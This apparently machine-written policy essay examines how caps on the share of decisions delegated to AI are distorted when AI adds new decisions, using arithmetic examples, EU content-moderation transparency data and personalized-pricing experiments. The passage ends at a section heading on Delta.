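# When AI adds decisions instead of replacing human ones: the growing denominator in measures of delegation

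## What a share of decisions measures, and why the total grows

The delegated share is the number of decisions machines make in a field divided by all the decisions counted, human and machine. If a lender's software decides 200 loan applications in a month and its staff decide the other 800, the delegated share is 20%. A share-based cap sets a maximum for this percentage. Such a cap is appealing as a limit on delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) because it is a single number that a legislator can state in one line and an inspector can compare across firms and years.

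The usual reason for such a limit is to keep people able to oversee and reverse what machines do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilizational catastrophe, describes a gradual way of losing that ability. Institutions hand over consequential decisions because AI systems look more capable or more reliable. Each transfer may be sensible on its own, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change the rules. On this account, the existential danger is the permanent loss of the means of revision, which does not happen every time AI takes over a human task. A cap on the delegated share is therefore a proxy that limits a countable quantity to protect people's ability to revise decisions, which is hard to measure. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*,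 note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

The problem with the proxy is its denominator, the total number of decisions. A displaced decision is one that a machine takes over from a person. An added decision is one that a machine makes about something nobody decided case by case before, as when a shop that used to charge everyone the same price starts quoting a separate one to each visitor. Added decisions increase both the machine count and the total, so the delegated share rises even if people make just as many decisions as before. "Growing denominator" describes this effect but is not an established term.

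### Limits by share and limits by kind

No law appears to cap the delegated share, and no proposal seems detailed enough to show what would be counted. The nearest thing is a forecast by Gartner, an advisory firm, that at least 30% of the world's top economies will introduce "certified human quotas" by 2032, according to HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas*. SBAM's *Will Human Quotas be the Next Frontier in Workforce Diversity?* (2025), a business association's post, describes these quotas as laws that would require a certain percentage of human involvement in automated work. Such a quota would also cap the machines' share, since if people must keep 70%, machines can have at most 30%. Neither account defines the total from which the percentage is calculated. An informal "30% rule" for automating tasks also circulates, but upGrad's *What is the 30% rule for AI?*, which recommends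 the rule, notes that it is not an official standard.

Legislators have instead regulated particular kinds of decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about a person that a system makes without meaningful human involvement (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and those that rely on one primarily must first have a person corroborate its output (SmarterArticles, *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026). Kobie's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) also describes the law as a ban on dismissal or discipline by a machine without human oversight. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* lists other American bills, some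 of which forbid businesses to rely solely on AI, some of which require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, and some of which only ask businesses to keep in-person assistance available.

A limit on the kinds of decision AI may make doesn't depend on the total number of decisions. California's rule applies to a dismissal in the same way whether the employer's software makes a hundred other decisions that week or a hundred million. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, calls on the companies that build the most advanced AI to disclose how far they have handed their own research and development to AI agents. One of the disclosures it proposes is a list of decisions that only people may authorize. It doesn't propose a cap on AI's share. It argues that existing measures,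 such as the fraction of code that AI writes, record quantity and are already saturated or soon will be, and that any proportion between humans and AI will from now on likely be "bloated and not representative".

### The arithmetic of a share

Call the total number of decisions at the start T, and let A be the number of them that machines already make. Machines now take over D decisions from people and make N new ones. The machine count rises to A + D + N. The total rises only by N, because a displaced decision was in it all along. The new delegated share is therefore

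(A + D + N) / (T + N).

If T = 1,000 and A = 100, the share starts at 10% and people make 900 decisions. The share rises to 40% if machines displace 300 human decisions and add none (400/1,000), or if they displace none and add 500 (600/1,500). People lose a third of their decisions in the first case but still make all 900 in the second.

Other histories also end at 40%. If we set the formula equal to a share s and rearrange it, we get D + (1 − s)N = sT − A, which for these numbers is D + 0.6N = 300. Every combination of displaced and added decisions that satisfies this equation gives the same share, including 150 displaced and 250 added. Because there is one equation and two unknowns, an inspector who sees only the 40% cannot tell whether people still make 900 decisions, 600, or something in between. The equation also implies that, at a share of 40%, an added decision changes the share six-tenths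 as much as a displaced one.

| What happens after the start | Human decisions on record | Machine decisions | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Machines displace 300 | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Machines add 500 | 900 | 600 | 40% |
| Machines displace 150 and add 250 | 750 | 500 | 40% |
| Machines displace 300, and the organization splits each remaining human decision into three approvals | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |

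A cap on the delegated share limits the number of machine decisions per human decision. Suppose the share may not exceed c. If people make H decisions and machines make M, the rule is M/(M + H) ≤ c, which rearranges to M ≤ H × c/(1 − c). For each human decision, machines may make at most about 0.43 decisions under a 30% cap, one under a 50% cap, and nine under a 90% cap.

In the example, a 30% cap allows at most 385 machine decisions alongside 900 human ones. Machines already make 100, so the organization can add only 285 more, even though people still make all 900 of their original decisions. If machines displace human decisions instead, the organization reaches the cap sooner, after 200, because each displaced decision also reduces the number of human decisions. Otherwise, the cap counts added and displaced decisions the same way, whether or not anyone has lost a say. To add all 500 machine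 decisions, the organization would need 1,400 human decisions alongside its 600 machine ones, so it would have to find 500 more decisions for people to make.

The share also becomes less informative as the machine count rises. If humans make 900 decisions and machines make a million, the delegated share is 99.91%. If machines then take over half of the human decisions, the share rises to 99.96%. Any small revision in how the machines log their work would outweigh that change of about a twentieth of a percentage point. At the start, the same loss of 450 human decisions would have moved the share from 10% to 55%.

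The count can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose machines take over 300 decisions, bringing their total to 400 and leaving people with 600, and the organization then records each human decision as three separate approvals, by the clerk, the supervisor and the department. The human count is now 1,800, and the delegated share is 400/2,200, or 18%. That is well under a 30% cap, though the original way of counting would put the share at 40%. A second signature on just 334 of the 600 human decisions would be enough to get under the cap, because 400 machine decisions make up less than 30% of the total once there are 934 human records. An organization may have good reasons to require extra signatures, but a share-based cap gives it another, and a signature given with little attention lowers the share as much as any other.

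California's corroboration requirement shows how such records could arise even when no one is trying to game a cap. SmarterArticles notes that the scoring and monitoring systems keep running under the new law, but a person must now look at the output and agree with it. It asks what counts as a human decision when the job is to check a machine's work against the machine's own numbers. The share depends on the answer. Suppose a person signs off on each of 400 machine decisions while people make 600 others unaided. If the signature is treated as part of the machine's decision, the share stays at 40%. If each signature is logged as an additional human decision, the share is 400/1,400, or 29%, just under the cap. If the signature turns the machine's decision into a human one, the share is zero.

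### What counts as one decision, and as a machine's

Every delegated share depends on a unit of count, the rule for what counts as one decision, so the same software serving the same customers can produce different shares. Suppose the 500 added decisions are prices that a shop's software sets for 500 customers. If each price is a decision, the share is 40%. If the unit is the pricing policy that generates them, machines have added one decision instead of 500, and the share is 101/1,001, or 10.1%. If a manager approved the policy, it could well be called a human decision, and adding the software then lowers the share slightly, from 10% to 9.99%.

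The case for the larger unit is that people make a decision when they design or approve a system, and what follows only carries it out. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken a narrower view in hiring. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* acknowledges that managers and specialists help design the models that score applicants, but says this alone does not amount to meaningful involvement in each score. Design happens long before any real decision about a person, so it cannot directly alter a particular outcome. The ICO was interpreting a duty, not measuring a share of decisions, but its reasoning favours the smaller unit, under which the total grows with every applicant the software scores.

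A second definition must settle when a decision counts as the machine's, since often a system ranks or recommends and a person acts. A working group in Colorado proposed in March 2026 that the state's duties should apply when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes An Updated Framework*, this means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring the candidates. The existing Colorado act has a lower threshold, since the system need only assist with a decision and be capable of altering it. Switching between two such thresholds can change a share as much as any real change in who decides. If software ranks the options in 300 of the 900 human decisions in the running example, the delegated share is 10% when ranking does not count as delegation and 40%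 when it does.

Others look at what the person does with the output. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) uses "delegation" only for cases where someone adopts an AI recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, comparison or deliberation. Asking a chatbot for background information would not normally qualify, but acting on its answer might. This definition is probably closer to what worries people about delegation, but it makes counting much harder, because the machine's log would look the same whether or not the user checked the answer. The paper notes that most existing studies examine intentions or self-reported use and do not observe reliance in consequential decisions.

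Different definitions can give very different results, as the consumer finance data in *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) show. The paper classifies 1.5 million real interactions with ChatGPT and Gemini, from 6,304 users in the United States and India, by what the user wanted and how much authority the user handed over. People overwhelmingly used the chatbots to retrieve financial information and form judgements, and rarely delegated execution. A regulator would therefore find a great deal of AI in household finance by counting every interaction that shaped a judgement, but very little by counting only execution.

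Another approach is to weight each decision instead of classifying it as human or machine. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives each decision a weight α between 0 and 1, and the action taken is α times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − α) times that of a reference process. If the AI recommends ordering 120 units, the reference process recommends 100 and α is 0.25, the firm orders 105. A weight captures partial reliance, which a count cannot, but it does not restore the information lost in a share. The average is 40% whether a thousand decisions each have a weight of 0.4 or 400 of them are fully delegated and the rest are not delegated at all. The reference process in that model is an independently validated procedure that may or may not include a person, so 1 − α does not measure human influence.

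### Why cheap decisions multiply

There is an economic reason to expect AI to add a great many decisions. Nobody decides everything case by case. Builders follow codes, and shops reorder the same quantity every week. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recall Herbert Simon's argument that people with bounded rationality resort to rules when they cannot adequately tell the important outcomes apart in a complex environment. When better prediction reduces the uncertainty, case-by-case decisions can replace the rule. Their example is the air conditioning in Google's data centres, where an AI system from the company's DeepMind unit made new decisions about energy use possible and the operation's energy use fell by 40%.

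The same three economists later worked out when the switch pays. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, use "rule" for taking the same action every time and "decision" for an action that varies with a prediction. Their basic model has two possible states of the world and two actions, each of which suits one state. Matching the action to the state pays R, and a mismatch pays the smaller amount r. The more common state occurs with probability p, so someone who always takes the action that suits it can expect pR + (1 − p)r. Someone who follows a prediction that is right with probability e can expect eR + (1 − e)r, less a cost λ for processing the information and attending to the choice. Following the prediction is the better course when

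(e − p)(R − r) ≥ λ.

The left-hand side is the gain in accuracy over the rule, multiplied by the stakes of getting the case right. It must be at least as large as the cost of deciding.

An invented example shows how the count responds when λ falls. A wholesaler's standing order is right 80% of the time and a forecast would be right 95% of the time, so deciding an order individually is worth 15% of what a mistake would cost. In a year the wholesaler places 10 orders where a mistake would cost $1,000, 100 where it would cost $100, 1,000 where it would cost $10 and 10,000 where it would cost $1.

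| Cost of deciding one order | Smallest stakes worth deciding about | Orders decided individually |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $66.67 | 110 |
| $1 | $6.67 | 1,110 |
| $0.10 | $0.67 | 11,110 |

When a decision costs $10, roughly the price of a few minutes of somebody's time, only the 110 largest orders are worth deciding individually, and the standing order covers the rest. When software cuts the cost to ten cents, all 11,110 are worth deciding. If people keep deciding the same 110 orders and software decides the others, the delegated share rises from zero to 99%, even though software has replaced no human decisions. Weighted by the money at stake, the share would be 50%. More accurate forecasts can also increase the number of decisions worth making. At a cost of $1 per decision, raising accuracy from 85% to 95% lowers the smallest stakes worth deciding about from $20 to $6.67.

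The wholesaler would also have a motive to let the software decide the 110 large orders, since that would save $9.90 on each. Cheap decisions encourage displacement as well as addition, and nothing in the model implies that a firm will do only one. But addition raises the software's share of decisions far more than displacement does. Handing over all 110 orders would move the share only from 99% to 100%, even though those orders are everything the wholesaler's staff used to decide.

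Firms do not switch from following a rule to making decisions as soon as prediction becomes cheap, because they have usually taken steps to limit the rule's losses. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish protection, which makes a bad outcome less likely, from insurance, which reduces the damage when one happens. For example, a retailer that orders too much insures itself with end-of-season sales and outlet shops. Both protection and insurance reduce the gain from deciding. For an order with $10 at stake, the forecast was worth $1.50 without either. If protection raises the rule's success rate from 80% to 85%, the forecast improves on it by 10 percentage points instead of 15, and if insurance recovers $4 of the loss, only $6 is at stake. The forecast is then worth 60 cents (0.10 × $6), so the cost of deciding has to fall another 90 cents before the firm gives up its rule.

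Such arrangements also affect any baseline, because after a while people stop noticing that the rule was a response to uncertainty. The authors' example is a town that requires brick in its building code because of the wolf in the children's story, and goes on building in brick after the wolves have gone. Similarly, airports fill with shops because everyone expects to wait in them, and the waiting then looks less like a problem that better prediction could reduce. A list of an organization's decisions at any date will leave out most of what its rules settle, because no one there thinks of those matters as open. The decisions added in later years therefore can't be worked out from today's T alone.

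In the basic formula, high stakes favour deciding over following a rule, but Agrawal and colleagues show that the incentive can reverse when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A rule can avoid the worse mistake by always taking the action that cannot lead to it, whereas someone who follows a fallible prediction will sometimes make it. A builder may therefore do better to use fire-resistant materials everywhere than to trust a forecast of where fires will start. Agrawal and colleagues also cite the economist Bresnahan's contrast between Amazon, which loses a sale when it makes a poor product recommendation, and Facebook, which can drive users away or start a controversy when it wrongly judges a post safe. Facebook therefore employs many people alongside its AI. If that is right, added decisions will tend to be small, since firms already handled the large ordinary cases individually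 and will keep rules where an error could be ruinous. This tendency comes from a theoretical model of when switching from rules to decisions is worthwhile, not from data on how often firms switch.

The model also does not require a machine to make the new decisions. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues listed new decision tasks among four direct effects of AI on work. They said that either people or machines might perform these tasks, depending on relative cost, and acknowledged that there were still few tangible examples. They thought that more decisions could increase demand for human judgement, by which they mean working out what each action would be worth in a given state of the world, while prediction estimates which state is the actual one. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) assume in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that only people can exercise judgement. With neither prediction nor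 judgement, their decision-maker chooses a safe default.

Whether this gives people more work depends on how often they have to exercise the judgement. A bank deciding whether to block a suspicious card payment needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. If it must weigh that afresh for each customer, λ stays high and the bank will do it only for large sums. If it can settle the values in advance and specify what to do at each level of suspicion, software can apply them to every payment at almost no cost. The bank has then made one decision or its software has made millions, depending on what counts as a decision.

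## Content moderation: billions of recorded decisions in the European Union

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts a platform removes or restricts. It resembles the bank's screening of card payments, since people set the rules in advance and software applies them to every post. The public records of who decides are unusually detailed because European Union law requires platforms to file a record of each restriction and state whether a machine made the decision.

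### From complaints to scores

In the early years of social media, moderators mainly looked at posts that users had reported. A post that drew no complaint stayed up without anyone deciding to keep it. Large platforms now check posts before anyone can complain. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general, describes automated systems that review content before it appears. These systems use signals such as images, sound, text and account behaviour to identify content that may break a rule.

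A score needs a threshold before it can lead to an action. At TikTok, a post goes up if the software finds no violation. If confidence in a violation is high, as it can be with nudity, the software removes the post automatically. It passes doubtful cases to a moderator. Instead of being removed, a post may be age-restricted or excluded from the recommendation feed. Moderators may also look again at a post that is attracting many views, and they handle users' appeals.

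The thresholds determine how much people decide. Suppose software removes every post that scores above 95 out of 100 and sends those between 70 and 95 to moderators. If a manager lowers the removal threshold to 90, the software takes over the posts between 90 and 95. The manager has made one decision, but thousands of decisions a day may have passed from people to the software. Lowering the review threshold from 70 to 60 would give moderators more posts to review.

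### The duty to give reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that removes or restricts a user's content to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cite the law or the term of service behind the restriction, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Article 17 also requires the platform to disclose any use of automation. Under Article 24(5), platforms send a copy without personal data to a public Transparency Database, which the Commission has run since 25 September 2023. Each record classifies the decision as fully, partly or not automated.

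In early September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed a count of 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Fully automated decisions accounted for 43% of the statements. InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026), a Greek report on the Commission's figures, gives a total of more than nine billion for the first half of 2025.

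This drop does not mean that platforms in general now moderate less than half as much as before. Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a data engineer's account of working with the files, attributes the large majority of statements to Google Shopping, mostly for delisted products. If so, almost any total across platforms mainly measures that one service. Maynard also estimates a couple of billion statements a month, about three times the rate implied by the Commission's latest total, so the account may better describe an earlier period.

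Figures for single platforms are more useful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' mandatory six-monthly transparency reports. The table gives the results for five of the eight. Its last two columns cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules, for which the two sources should agree.

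| Platform | Statements filed | How the platform labelled its decisions | Own-initiative actions in the database | Own-initiative actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partly automated | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
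| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| X | 0.2 million | Nearly all not automated | None | 20.9 million |

Few of the recorded decisions now start with a formal complaint. Only about 187,000 of Facebook's 184 million statements followed a notice of illegal content from a user or a recognized flagging organization.

The labels are much less reliable. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, labelled none of its statements as fully automated, yet its transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest's own report also shows very high levels of solely automated action. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible because practically all of them took effect on the day the content appeared. YouTube reported 30 million own-initiative actions against users' content but filed statements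 for only 170,000.

Some of this may be poor compliance, but the categories are also unclear. Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission to explicitly define solely, partially and non-automated moderation. Pinterest's delegated share is at most 1% if only fully automated decisions count, and at least 99% if partly automated ones count too.

Gaps in filing would also make it harder for an inspector to check a cap every month. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year and typically filed decisions more than two weeks after making them. Whenever it stopped filing, the automated share across the eight platforms would fall, even though no platform had changed how it moderated.

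Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) were among the first to find that platforms reported heavy automation in their own reports but not in the database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites earlier work in which platforms met the formal requirements but left out many informative optional details. The design of the form may also contribute to these problems. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' terms and conditions and found that the categories overlap, so a platform often has to choose among several plausible ones. The most common violation listed on the Commission's home page is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". In December 2026, officials and platforms were still discussing inconsistencies between the database and the platforms' reports, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency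 obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

### The posts that platforms leave up

The database covers only restrictions. When software scans a post and leaves it up, the platform files nothing because there is no restriction to explain. But the same scoring process produces both outcomes, and leaving a post up can also be a mistake. Platforms must report the recall of their automated systems, the proportion of violating content that the systems catch. Facebook reported 52% for the second half of 2025 and TikTok 94%. Taken at face value, Facebook's figure means its software missed nearly half of the violating content, and the database has no record of those misses.

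The automated share of TikTok's moderation decisions worldwide depends on whether the videos left up are counted. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos in the first quarter of 2026 and that automated systems removed 178,014,154 of them, or 96.7%. The removals were about 0.5% of uploads, which implies roughly 36.8 billion uploads. If software screened every upload and people made only the other six million removals, the automated share of all decisions, including those to leave videos up, was about 99.98%.

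That calculation leaves out the videos that moderators examined and allowed, which TikTok's figures do not include. If moderators allowed ten videos for each one they removed, they made 66 million decisions and the automated share was still 99.8%.

### Fewer human removals and fewer moderators

The table repeats the calculation for earlier quarters to show how human removals changed as automation grew. Its figures for the second quarter of 2025 come from ICT Frame's *TikTok Q2 2025 Enforcement Report*, and those for the fourth quarter come from ITWeb. The last column again assumes that software screened every upload and that people made only the removals not credited to automation.

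| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Other removals | Automated share of removals | Automated share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 189.6 million | 164.0 million | 25.6 million | 86.5% | 99.91% |
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.5 million | 22.8 million | 87.0% | 99.93% |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 6.0 million | 96.7% | 99.98% |

Removals not credited to automation fell by 77% while the total hardly changed, which looks like displacement. But most of the fall came between two consecutive quarters, so TikTok may have changed how it classifies removals as well as who makes them. The change is clear in the automated share of removals, because total removals were stable. Automated removals as a share of all uploads changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

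TikTok reports in its California filing that moderators removed 60% fewer videos for shocking and graphic content over the course of 2024 as software took on more of them. The company presents this as a benefit to moderators, who see less distressing material. That seems fair, and it is a reason not to treat every decision that moves from a person to software as a loss.

The European figures are harder to compare over time because TikTok changed what it counted. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025, and the total for the second half was about 112 million. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the second total included comments for the first time. Worldwide video removals did not rise over the same year, so most of the fourfold increase probably came from counting comments. For the second half,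 TikTok's report also lists 259 million own-initiative actions, and the database holds 169 million statements. These totals may be higher partly because removals are only one type of restriction.

TikTok's EU totals for the two latest half-years both include comments. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the 112 million removals in the second half of 2025 and, according to Social Media Today, 94.1% of about 104 million in the first half of 2026. On these figures, removals that involved a person fell from about 6.9 million to 6.1 million, a much smaller decline than in the worldwide video figures.

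The number of moderators has fallen over a longer period. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that TikTok had 6,287 people moderating EU content in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024. By the first half of 2026 TikTok had 3,738, although that was 64 more than in the previous half-year. Shopifreaks (2026), a trade newsletter, reports that Meta cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900, in line with its plan to shift the work to AI.

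The number of moderators is a poor measure of how many decisions they make. Platforms list moderators by language, so a person who speaks two languages can appear twice, and some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handle content from outside the EU. Removals also leave out most of what moderators do. If TikTok's 3,738 moderators each worked 125 days in the half-year, 6.1 million removals would be only 13 per person per day. People reviewing posts full time presumably decide far more cases than that, including many in which they leave the post up. The evidence therefore supports a fall in human removals at TikTok and in staffing at both companies, but it doesn't show how far the total number of human decisions fell.

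### Appeals

The act limits automation in appeals without capping the share of decisions that are automated. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide users' complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Software may still sort the complaints, find the relevant rule and propose an answer. Article 20(6) sets no minimum time for a person to spend on a case, so a platform could comply by having staff reconsider each case carefully or do little more than sign off on it.

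According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in roughly the act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Courts could not review nearly that many appeals. Even so, users appealed only a small fraction of all decisions, since platforms reported more than nine billion in the first half of 2025 alone.

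Users are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so a 30% reversal rate does not mean that 30% of all restrictions are wrong. TikTok told the Commission that 97.6% of its automated removals were correct. This self-reported figure could be true even if a large share of appeals succeeded.

The number of appeals also depends on how easy it is to appeal. In November 2026 the Commission legally bound Meta to its commitments to simplify reporting and appeals on Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content and will need no more than two. A shorter appeals form could lead to millions more human decisions without any change in how posts are scored.

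Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The number of disputes has since grown. Hughes (2026), who heads Appeals Centre Europe, writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026.

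The bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms, and reviewers often lack the material they need to judge a case. Appeals Centre Europe complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content at issue.

The Transparency Database does not help an outsider follow a case from removal to appeal, because its records contain no information that identifies the user or the post. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which tests what different decision records preserve, notes that the Commission's documentation for the database covers points (a) to (e) of Article 17(3) but not point (f), the requirement to tell users how they can seek redress. A researcher can therefore count fully automated restrictions but cannot tell from the database how many a person later reversed.

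### What a 50% cap would do

A 50% cap on fully automated decisions, or one machine decision for each human one, would change nothing across the whole database, because platforms label only 43% of decisions as fully automated. If the cap applied to each platform separately, TikTok's labels for the second half of 2025 would exceed it, while those of Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X would not. Yet Trujillo and colleagues gave TikTok's statements the top mark for completeness and X's the lowest mark on every criterion. TikTok could meet the cap by having a person confirm removals in batches and relabelling them as partly automated.

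Suppose a regulator ignored the labels and counted TikTok's EU removals in the first half of 2026. People took part in about 6.1 million and software made the other 98 million. To comply without more human work, TikTok would have to stop about 92 million automated removals. If 97.6% of automated removals are correct, about 90 million of those would have been correct and about two million mistaken.

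TikTok could instead keep the total at 104 million and have people decide half. Moderators would have to decide another 46 million removals, or about 98 each per working day. An hour a day would give each moderator 37 seconds per removal. That may be enough for an obvious spam comment, so this version of the cap could add some real human review, though it would take considerable staff time. But the cap does not specify which removals people should examine, and TikTok would save money by giving them the quickest ones and leaving the difficult cases and account bans to software.

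If the regulator also counted posts that software screens and leaves up, people could not properly review half of the decisions. Half of the 36.8 billion videos uploaded worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 is 18.4 billion. TikTok says it has thousands of safety staff, but even 100,000 reviewers working 62 days in the quarter would each have to decide on almost 3,000 videos a day, or one every eight or nine seconds of a seven-hour shift. Many of the videos would run longer than that, so reviewers would be approving them without watching them in full.

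The cheaper way to comply would be to stop screening most videos. With six million human removals, TikTok's software could decide on six million videos, and nearly all the rest would go up unexamined until somebody complained. Some people would welcome less screening, but the cap would reduce it without anyone having weighed the speech gained against the abuse missed, because an unexamined post involves no decision and so does not count.

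Appeals would distort the incentive further, because each appeal that a person decides adds a human decision to the total. If software removes 100 posts and nobody appeals, the delegated share is 100%. If all 100 authors appeal and a person decides each case, the share falls to 50% and the platform complies. A careless platform would attract more appeals than a careful one, so it could have a lower delegated share.

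## Individualized pricing: one policy or millions of prices

European law requires platforms to file a separate statement for each content moderation restriction, so each restriction can be counted as one decision. Pricing has no such rule. A shop that charges everyone $4.99 for a box of cereal can be counted as making one decision or one per customer. The choice hardly matters while everyone pays the same, but it matters a great deal once software quotes each customer a separate price.

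### Prices that nobody varied

Large retail chains make far fewer pricing decisions than they could. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though customers and competitors differ widely from store to store. They estimated how strongly demand responds to price in different stores, and calculated that the median chain gives up about $16 million in profit a year by not charging the most profitable price in each.

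A chain with 20,000 products and 500 stores needs 20,000 prices if it charges the same everywhere and 10 million if every store has its own. Someone has to work out the extra prices, and with paper labels someone also has to replace the tags. Software can calculate the prices. Electronic shelf labels are small screens that a shop updates over a network, so nobody has to replace tags by hand. Everyone at a shelf sees the same label, so these screens mainly make it cheaper to vary prices by store or hour. An online shop can also vary them by person.

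The cost of deciding is probably not the main obstacle, though, since $16 million a year would pay for a large pricing department. DellaVigna and Gentzkow highlight managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image as possible explanations. Cheaper software does little to protect the brand's image, because it doesn't make customers any less resentful of paying more than their neighbours.

The starting point is not completely uniform either. *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?* (Kim and Navarrete, 2026) shows that the degree of uniformity varies between products within the same food category. Even when each chain charges one price everywhere, price levels differ between places because they have different chains and products.

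### Two experiments at ZipRecruiter

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports a test of person-by-person pricing at ZipRecruiter, an online service that matches employers with job seekers. In 2015 ZipRecruiter charged small employers a flat $99 a month. For about a month from 28 August, it randomly quoted each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices between $19 and $399. About 24% subscribed at $99 and 11% at $399, so the higher price brought in roughly $44 per prospective customer, compared with $24 at the lower price. An extra subscriber cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so revenue is a good guide to profit.

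Before seeing a price, each employer filled in a form about itself and the job. Dubé and Misra converted 12 of the items on it, such as the state, the job category and the benefits on offer, into 133 yes-or-no variables. They then fitted a model in which an employer with characteristics x subscribes at price p with probability

P(x, p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(x) − b(x)p)).

Here a(x) measures how attractive the service is to such employers apart from its price, and b(x), normally negative, measures how much a higher price deters them. For each employer, the software looked for the price with the highest expected revenue, p × P(x, p), averaged over the remaining uncertainty about a and b.

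The best single price by this method was $327. The personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. ZipRecruiter's managers set a ceiling of $499, partly because they feared higher prices would damage customers' goodwill. They also wanted every price to end in a 9, which left about 40 possible prices. A second experiment, in October and November 2015, tested the resulting prices on new customers.

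| Price quoted | Prospective customers | Share who subscribed | Revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 for everyone | 1,360 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 for everyone | 1,430 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalized, up to $499 | 2,485 | 15% | $41.59 |

Personalized prices earned ZipRecruiter 84% more than its old flat price, but most of the gain came from charging more, since a flat $249 achieved four-fifths of it. Personalized prices earned 10% more than the flat $249, and the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.069). In the Bronx Times opinion article *Governor Hochul*, however, the sponsors of a New York bill against such pricing attribute an 84% rise in ZipRecruiter's profits to its use of customers' data.

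Dubé and Misra estimated the effect on customers using consumer surplus, the gap between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay. Compared with a flat $327, personalized prices without a ceiling would reduce total consumer surplus by 25%. Surplus would fall even though 63% of employers would be offered a lower price, because some of the others would face much higher ones. With the $499 ceiling, the loss is only 2% compared with the flat $327, but 11% compared with the flat $249. The model would have quoted prices to just as many employers without the ceiling, so counting each quote as a delegated decision would give the same delegated share either way, even though the ceiling removed most of the estimated loss.

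People chose the objective, the ceiling and the rounding, and the model calculated each price within those limits. The delegated share in the second experiment depends on what is counted. People chose all three pricing policies, so the share of policies delegated is zero. The model set 2,485 of the 5,275 quoted prices, or 47%. But the other 2,790 quotations used only two prices, both chosen by people, while the model's quotations used about 40. If each distinct price counts once per policy, the model set about 40 of 42 prices, or 95%.

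ZipRecruiter raised its flat price to $249 shortly after the first experiment and kept that base price until at least May 2021. Here, a better model of demand mainly helped managers choose a better single price, so such a model doesn't always lead a company to make more decisions.

### What Delta's 3% measured

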